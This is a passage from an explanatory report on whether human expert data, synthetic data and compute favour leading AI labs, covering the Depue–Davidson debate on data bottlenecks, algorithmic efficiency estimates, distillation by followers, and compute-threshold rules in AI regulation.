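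Developers with less compute buy expert data too. Kourabi and Patel believe access to RL environments played a huge part in improving two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Zhipu's GLM-4.6. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

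"More data" can mean several things. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought (and not the Davidson who tested models' recall of facts), separates them in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026):

- **Quantity** is more data of a kind the lab already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more programming tasks of the same difficulty.
- **Quality** is data that shows the same skills at a higher level, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard problems.
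- **Coverage** is data about knowledge or skills that the dataset lacks. A lab may have thousands of finished financial models, for example, but no record of how an analyst builds one.

This distinction helps to explain why labs keep paying people even though synthetic data works. Rewriting mostly produces more data. AI feedback and checkable rewards can raise quality where a judge or program can distinguish good work from bad. But a model can't learn from any of these methods how a particular hospital schedules its operations, unless someone has recorded that or the model can find it out.

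Public benchmarks give some idea of how much work labs have yet to cover. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to an official list of American occupations and found that the benchmarks covered 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks. They covered 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Labs' private training data may cover different work from the public benchmarks, and Mercor sells the kind of data that would fill the gaps.

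### Depue's argument for coverage

Depue argues that labs already have a method, pretraining followed by RL, that needs only minor improvements to teach models most economically valuable work, but that they lack data about the work. The internet gave labs a one-time supply of data they didn't have to produce, and they will soon have used most of its good text. RL postponed the problem because the web also contained math and programming tasks that a computer could mark, but labs are running out of hard tasks.

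As evidence, Depue observes that models usually perform worst in fields where data is private, expensive or not in digital form. He thinks they would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if labs had the same amount of data for each. This is plausible, but accounting can also be harder to check than programming. Programmers routinely write tests for their code, while two good accountants may disagree about an unusual transaction. Models might therefore remain worse at accounting even with as much data.

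Depue next argues that even a perfectly efficient learner can't learn what nobody has recorded. Much of the knowledge that organisations run on exists only in employees' heads or in undocumented routines. This is correct, since a model can't work out such facts by thinking, just as it can't work out yesterday's football results. But labs don't necessarily have to collect the knowledge before they release a model. One reader replied to the essay that a model could instead learn on the job, from a company's private data, without passing anything back to the lab. Labs would then need better learning methods more than they needed the data.

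Depue also expects additional data to become more valuable as models improve. An AI system that can do 99% of a job still needs a person for the rest, so data on the last 1% may be worth much more than earlier data that improved the system by the same amount. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, makes a similar claim in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), which announced that the company had raised $750 million. Foody has an interest in the claim being true.

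From this, Depue forecasts that labs will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. To reach that, spending would have to almost double every year from $7 billion in mid-2026. He also calls growth of more than tenfold "quite reasonable", which implies more than $70 billion but not necessarily $100 billion. OpenAI's 2025 plan implied growth of about 52% a year, which would bring spending to about $37 billion by 2030.

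The forecast also assumes that spending on data will become comparable to spending on compute. Barber and Denain give a projection of $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure. The $1 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on experts and environments in 2025 was therefore only about a tenth of its research and development compute spending that year.

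### Davidson's argument that data will slow progress without stopping it

Davidson agrees that much of this is true today. He thinks a shortage of good text is already reducing the gains from scaling pretraining, and that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Labs have plenty of code but little data showing how a good researcher decides what to try next. If RL continues to generalise poorly, they may also have to build tasks for most parts of a researcher's job. Drew's *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs* reported in September 2025 that some AI researchers had already started recording their own work for this purpose.

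Davidson disagrees with Depue about what happens after AI systems match human researchers. He expects a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without needing many more chips. He considers whether each kind of data shortage would stop it.

He argues that a shortage in the quantity of data wouldn't prevent an explosion, because progress in software means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data, and because researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. He concedes that some improvements work only in larger training runs and that this could plausibly prevent an explosion, but he counts that as a shortage of compute rather than data.

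Labs have so far improved the quality of their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate what they know. Both methods rely on existing skills, so they stop working once a model is better than the best experts. Above this "human-quality ceiling", AI systems must create better examples than any they have seen. They can do this by thinking about a problem for a long time and training on the result, or by setting tasks whose solutions are easier to check than to find. This takes more work than copying an expert, so progress slows.

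Davidson thinks it would still accelerate, because the loss of human examples makes each later step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose that each new generation of AI would otherwise take half as long to develop as the one before. These invented figures show how many months each generation would take:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage of data | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
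| Every generation takes 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Delay factor doubles each time (2×, 4×, 8×, 16×) | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the second row, progress is slower but still speeds up. It fails to speed up only if the difficulty grows as quickly as in the last row. The evidence on how quickly the difficulty grows is mixed. In many areas data has already come close to the ceiling, and Davidson thinks it plausible that progress there hasn't slowed, which would suggest a small effect. But in most of the self-grading experiments described earlier, improvement shrank quickly from round to round, as it would if the difficulty kept growing. Those experiments used much weaker models and usually had no outside check.

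The third shortage is one of coverage, and Davidson calls its cost a "paradigm tax". His argument runs as follows:

1. When AI systems first match human researchers, they will probably still need far more examples than a person to learn something new.
2. Their skill will therefore depend on the millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people have written about today's methods.
3. They will then invent new methods, for which no such material exists.
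4. A few papers on a new method won't teach it well to a model that needs so many examples, so the systems may fall below human level at using their own inventions.
5. They can write a large and varied body of training material about it, or find ways to learn from less, but both take time and compute.

Once AI systems can learn a new method from a few examples, the tax disappears. Davidson would be surprised if the tax and the quality ceiling together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

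### Learning the rest of the economy

AI systems that were expert at AI research would still lack data about most other jobs. Davidson expects them to learn those jobs quickly because they would have developed much better learning methods. He distinguishes a trained model, which often does badly outside its field, from the method that trained it. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method can train a network for either game.

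If an AI system could learn a job from about as much experience as a person needs, collecting the data might take only months. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months, which would provide over 300 years of experience per occupation. Companies might refuse to share their private data because it sets them apart from competitors. He suggests that an AI company could pay them more than the data is worth to them, or train a separate model that only they could use. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

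This part of the argument depends on forecasts that AI systems will automate AI research, find learning methods at least as efficient as a person's, and persuade companies to share their data. The human brain shows that such efficient learning is possible, but Davidson says it is unclear how much more data-efficient language model training has become. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, better methods needed about a fifth as much text to get the same results, but the datasets were very small.

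Depue's case depends on the opposite forecast, that progress in data efficiency will stay slow and unpredictable. The two agree that models need information about real work. They differ mainly over how much a model will need for each job, and so how much of this information people will have to produce.

### Evidence that could decide between them

The most direct test is to measure transfer between fields. A lab could train a model with RL on programming and mathematics alone, then measure how much it improved at accounting. If the improvement grew with the amount of RL, labs would need fewer accounting tasks, and Depue's case would weaken. Transfer measured so far is limited, but Davidson's longer-term forecast requires the learning method to transfer, not the skills. A better test of his forecast is whether a method developed on programming also lets a model learn unfamiliar accounting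 software from few examples. If the method worked well only on programming, his forecast would look doubtful.

Total spending on human data is a poor test because both views allow it to rise for several years. Vendors' revenue could grow even after the labs need less human data. According to 茄子, Mercor expects makers of foundation models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030 because start-ups and large companies will be buying more.

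A more useful figure would be the number of hours of expert work it takes to bring a model up to a given standard in a new occupation. If that number fell sharply from one model to the next, it would support Davidson's view, and if it stayed level or rose, it would support Depue's. Labs probably have such figures but don't publish them.

Outsiders can compare spending with progress only crudely. Mercor's annualised revenue roughly quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026, while Epoch AI's capability index rose no faster than before. Spending per point on the index has therefore probably risen, which seems to support Depue. But the index covers few of the office tasks that labs have started buying, so the extra spending may have produced improvements that the index doesn't measure.

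Mathematics may offer an early test of whether the quality of human data limits how good models can become, since models have begun to prove things that no mathematician had. If they keep improving as fast as they did when they could still learn from better human solutions, that limit matters little in mathematics. But mathematics is a favourable case because it has proof checkers. If a model became better than every lawyer, there would be no similar way to check which of its new legal arguments were good.

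## Do synthetic data and AI feedback favour labs with the most compute?

The labs with the most compute have an advantage in reaching new abilities first, and they may well get furthest beyond human data, but so far their lead over the best followers seems to last only months. Catching up takes much less compute than leading, because followers can copy methods that work, train on the leaders' outputs and use better algorithms.

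### Where the compute goes

Models write synthetic text, grade answers and filter documents on the same kinds of chips that train them, so a lab with more chips can make more data. This advantage is small for some kinds of data. Rewriting web pages with a small model takes a few per cent of the compute for a training run, and an AI preference label costs less than a cent. Chips matter much more when a model searches for solutions to hard problems. AlphaProof's most demanding method used 500 TPU-days per problem, and few organisations could afford to use it on thousands of problems.

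DeepSeek's paper on R1 includes a bill, calculated at a rental price of $2 an hour for each H800 chip:

| Step | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| RL for the experimental R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Making the examples took about 3% of the chip time. The share rises to 72% if it includes training R1-Zero, which arguably counts as part of making the data because R1-Zero wrote some of the reasoning that R1 learned from. The total cost excludes the experiments that led to the final method and the training of the base model, which cost about $5.6 million at the same price for chip time.

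Such experiments can cost far more than the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of each company's research and development (R&D) compute spending went to the final runs behind its released models, for OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). The two Chinese companies had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

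| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Nobody outside the companies knows how much went to synthetic data. The figures show that research costs more than final runs, but not that generating data does. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

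OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on R&D compute, but only about 15 times as much on final runs. This fits the idea that a follower can skip many experiments by seeing what works for the leader. Z.ai doesn't fit this pattern, because final runs made up a similar share of its R&D compute spending to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% if its Hailuo video models are excluded. With three companies and wide margins of error, Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion.

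Anthropic published some figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). AI-driven R&D took about 12% of its R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Neither figure shows how much compute went to synthetic data or RL.

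A leading lab can also generate data with models that nobody else can use. Anthropic had unreleased internal models in August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article in which Kaplan published the company's loss curve. The November model scored 186.3 on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of 6.9 points that is larger than the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. A lab can use a private model to generate training data for its smaller models and grade their outputs, but this helps less with improving its strongest model, because it has no stronger model to train it with.

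### Small training runs at the frontier

Anthropic has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including RL, which suggests that the best models don't always require enormous training runs. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, because research keeps getting more productive.

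OpenAI's GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5 but took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI focused on post-training, which was then bringing larger gains than pre-training for the same compute. But the company couldn't quickly expand post-training to the scale of GPT-4.5's total training. Epoch AI adds that trying to do this with a base model as large as GPT-4.5's would have run into limits on time and on compute for experiments.

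A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still cost about $250 million at the midpoints of Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip prices and efficiency, which is more than Z.ai spent on all its R&D compute in a year. RL would cost more per FLOP because it uses chips less efficiently. For Anthropic, though, $250 million is a small part of the budget. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which presumably includes the cost of serving customers. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

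A small final training run can depend on a very large research budget. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and 机器之心 attributes its importance to how much of it experiments, synthetic data and RL use.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by placing 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. The next step, as Epoch AI describes it, is to separate the gains that came from more compute from those that came from better software. In a simplified form, suppose that

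C = k·log₁₀(F) + s·t

- C is a model's capability.
- F is its training compute.
- t is the date, in years.
- k is the gain from ten times as much compute.
- s is the yearly gain from better methods with the same compute.

If ten times the compute adds k points and better methods add s points a year, a year of better methods cuts the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 10^(s/k). With k = 10 and s = 7.8, that factor is 10^0.78, or about six, which is roughly the yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated.

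Other estimates differ widely. An earlier one, for 2012 to 2023, was about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16- to 60-fold. The difference has large consequences for how soon a follower can afford what the leader has done:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the same ability takes a tenth of the compute |
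|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months |
| 6× | 15 months |
| 16× | 10 months |
| 60× | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because the threefold figure covers only pretraining, while MIRI's figures include post-training, which improved quickly after 2023. MIRI measured how fast compute requirements fell at each of several capability levels. The median of those rates is 16-fold, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. MIRI's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

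The measured fall in compute also depends on how efficiently the first lab trained its model. Suppose a lab reaches a new level with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, when the best methods of the time would have needed only 10²⁶. If another developer gets there a year later with 10²⁵, the compute has fallen thirtyfold from the first model but only tenfold from what was already possible. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's essay objected that two inefficiently trained models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, accounted for most of the result. MIRI's method is still reasonable for predicting when followers will match an actual model, but it is less suitable for measuring how fast the best methods improve.

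Gains from better data can also be mistaken for gains from better algorithms. The LessWrong discussion *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* gives the example of DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher, which matched two 2023 model families on the HellaSwag test with roughly a tenth of the compute. No method described in Gopher's paper obviously explains this, so the model's training text probably helped. A lab that is behind and trains on a stronger model's outputs will look even more efficient, because the estimate leaves out the compute used to build that stronger model.

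### Better algorithms need compute too

If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, better methods account for slightly more than half of the combined growth. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share of overall progress higher, at perhaps 60% or 80%. It also lists compute for experiments among the things better methods require, so a lab still needs chips to develop the algorithms that would substitute for them.

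Tadepalli applied one formula for this relationship to Anthropic. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

With the same researchers, doubling the compute would make progress about 37% faster. A lab with 35 times the compute, as OpenAI has compared with MiniMax, would progress about five times as fast. That advantage is large, but much smaller than the difference in spending. The comparison assumes that each lab has to discover everything for itself.

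METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI systems doing research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more compute for their experiments. AI's share falls below half when the calculation includes that extra compute.

Compute may become more important as AI systems do more of the research, because labs would then use chips for labour as well as experiments. If compute could supply all the research labour, the two exponents would add up to 1, and 35 times the compute would make progress 35 times as fast. Judging by Anthropic's figure of 12% for AI-driven R&D, labs were still far from this in July 2026, but they may be moving towards it quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling roughly every month.

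Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also treat better algorithms as partly a product of spending on compute. In their model, slower growth in compute reduces both the size of training runs and the rate at which researchers improve methods. They assume that AI systems can't set off runaway software progress without more compute, so their model can't be used to rule out that possibility.

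### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation lets a follower benefit from compute it did not pay for, because it can train its model on the answers that a competitor sells.

DeepSeek showed how well this can work by distilling its R1 model into smaller open models. It trained them on about 800,000 examples from R1, without RL. For comparison, it also trained one of the models with RL for more than 10,000 steps.

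| Model | Training | AIME 2024, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Imitating R1 | 28.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Imitating R1 | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Imitating R1 | 72.6% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | RL without R1's examples | 47.0% |
| R1 | Full method | 79.8% |

By imitating R1, the 32-billion-parameter model came close to R1's score on this test and did far better than it had with its own RL. None of the students in the table matched R1. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond current limits might still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL, which is where compute matters most.

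Leading labs say that rivals copy their models. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in a distillation campaign, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. That is about 16 times as many examples as DeepSeek used to distil R1. If each answer had 2,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens, the collection would have cost about $390,000, or less than 0.3% of MiniMax's yearly spending on R&D compute.

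It is often hard to prove from a model's behaviour that its developer copied another model. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but the web now contains so much model-written text that GLM-5 could have picked this up without deliberate distillation.

An outsider learns less from a model than its owner can. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, and companies rarely give customers that much access. They can also hide a model's reasoning and close suspicious accounts. Followers can still learn that a method works, which saves them from testing many that don't. Anthropic evidently considers this knowledge valuable, since it removed from METR's assessment evidence that could have accelerated other developers.

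### How long a lead lasts

Followers have often matched breakthroughs quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI still thought such imitation probably wasn't enough for followers to catch up with the leaders.

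The best recent figure for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, is for cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Z.ai spent about a twenty-third as much as OpenAI on R&D compute in the periods Denain and Wu compared, although its spending may have grown a lot since.

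A model's lag in cybersecurity may not predict its lag in other fields. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on a visual one, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. An open model could be close to the frontier in mathematics and far behind in office work. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so test scores may make followers look closer to the frontier than they are.

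Leading labs are also close to one another. In Ho and colleagues' data from 2025, the ten best models, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so that gap was equivalent to a little over four months of progress. Compute alone didn't determine the order. The commenter on MIRI's estimate cited Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 as examples of developers using a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

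Comparisons between released models understate the leaders' advantage. Anthropic's unreleased models from September and November 2026 both scored higher on AECI than Fable 5.2, its best public model, so a developer that matched Fable 5.2 could still be behind Anthropic. Faster progress also widens the gap in ability, even if the lag in time stays the same. If AI systems improve twice as fast, a developer that stays six months behind will be twice as far behind in ability.

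A lab could protect its lead by not releasing its best models, which would stop rivals from distilling them. But it would then have to pay for its chips without the revenue those models could earn. It might accept that if the models made its own research much faster, since it could then use a lead of a few months to get further ahead. So far, labs have kept releasing new models that followers can learn from.

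Followers can also still rent a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Their share may rise, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. If it does, later followers may find it harder to buy the chips they need, even as each ability requires fewer of them.

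### Data that money buys without chips

A rich lab can also buy data that others can't get. Sellers of RL environments charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights, so 1,000 tasks at $2,000 each would cost $8 million to $10 million instead of $2 million. The higher price is about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter, but it could be most of the data budget for a start-up with few customers.

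A lab with exclusive training tasks may not remain the only one with the resulting skill. A competitor can distil the skill from the released model without seeing the tasks, or hire other experts to make similar ones. The advantage should last longest where useful information exists in only one place, such as a company's private records, and the model's answers reveal little of it.

A product with many users also gives its developer feedback. Users' requests show what they want from a model, and a rejected code edit suggests where the model failed. A firm such as Cursor can get this feedback about programming without having the most compute. But better products tend to attract more users, so a lab that is ahead may also get more of the feedback that helps it improve. Privacy rules and contracts with business customers limit how much of this data a company can use.

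### Rules based on training compute

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on advanced AI, both use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for a frontier model, according to 机器之心. This was a convenient way to identify the leading labs when they needed more compute than everyone else. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and projected that the number of such models would grow rapidly. But if most Claude models released in 2026 fell below the threshold, it would exclude some of the most capable models.

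Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this argument on the day Kaplan's article appeared. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP since June. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. McCandlish also wanted rules to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

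Even the lower threshold would become outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for about 15 months of progress, or only 7 to 10 months at MIRI's rates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, so a threshold of 10²⁵ might already miss that model unless the law also counted RL compute.

The same problem affects proposals for stricter controls. Barnett (2025), a researcher at MIRI, describes thresholds above which governments would monitor training runs, require developers to report them, or possibly ban them, and says algorithmic progress complicates this approach. On LessWrong, backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption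 that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to make them dangerous.

Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. McCandlish's statement was about most Claude models, so the strongest could have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the new methods of 2026 cut the compute needed to a third, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. Inspectors could then detect an attempt for some time, though each further improvement in methods would shorten that time.

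Governments could instead track all of a company's compute, including what it uses for experiments. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Tadepalli's analysis also favours limits on R&D compute over limits on single training runs, because experiments produce better algorithms, which let a developer stay below a threshold.

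*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload with its chip-hours and purpose, then publish the totals. In one illustration, limits reduce research on making models more capable from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. Dean and Larsen warn that a basic log wouldn't be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to disguise such research. They think inspectors could keep the error to about 6% with further auditing.
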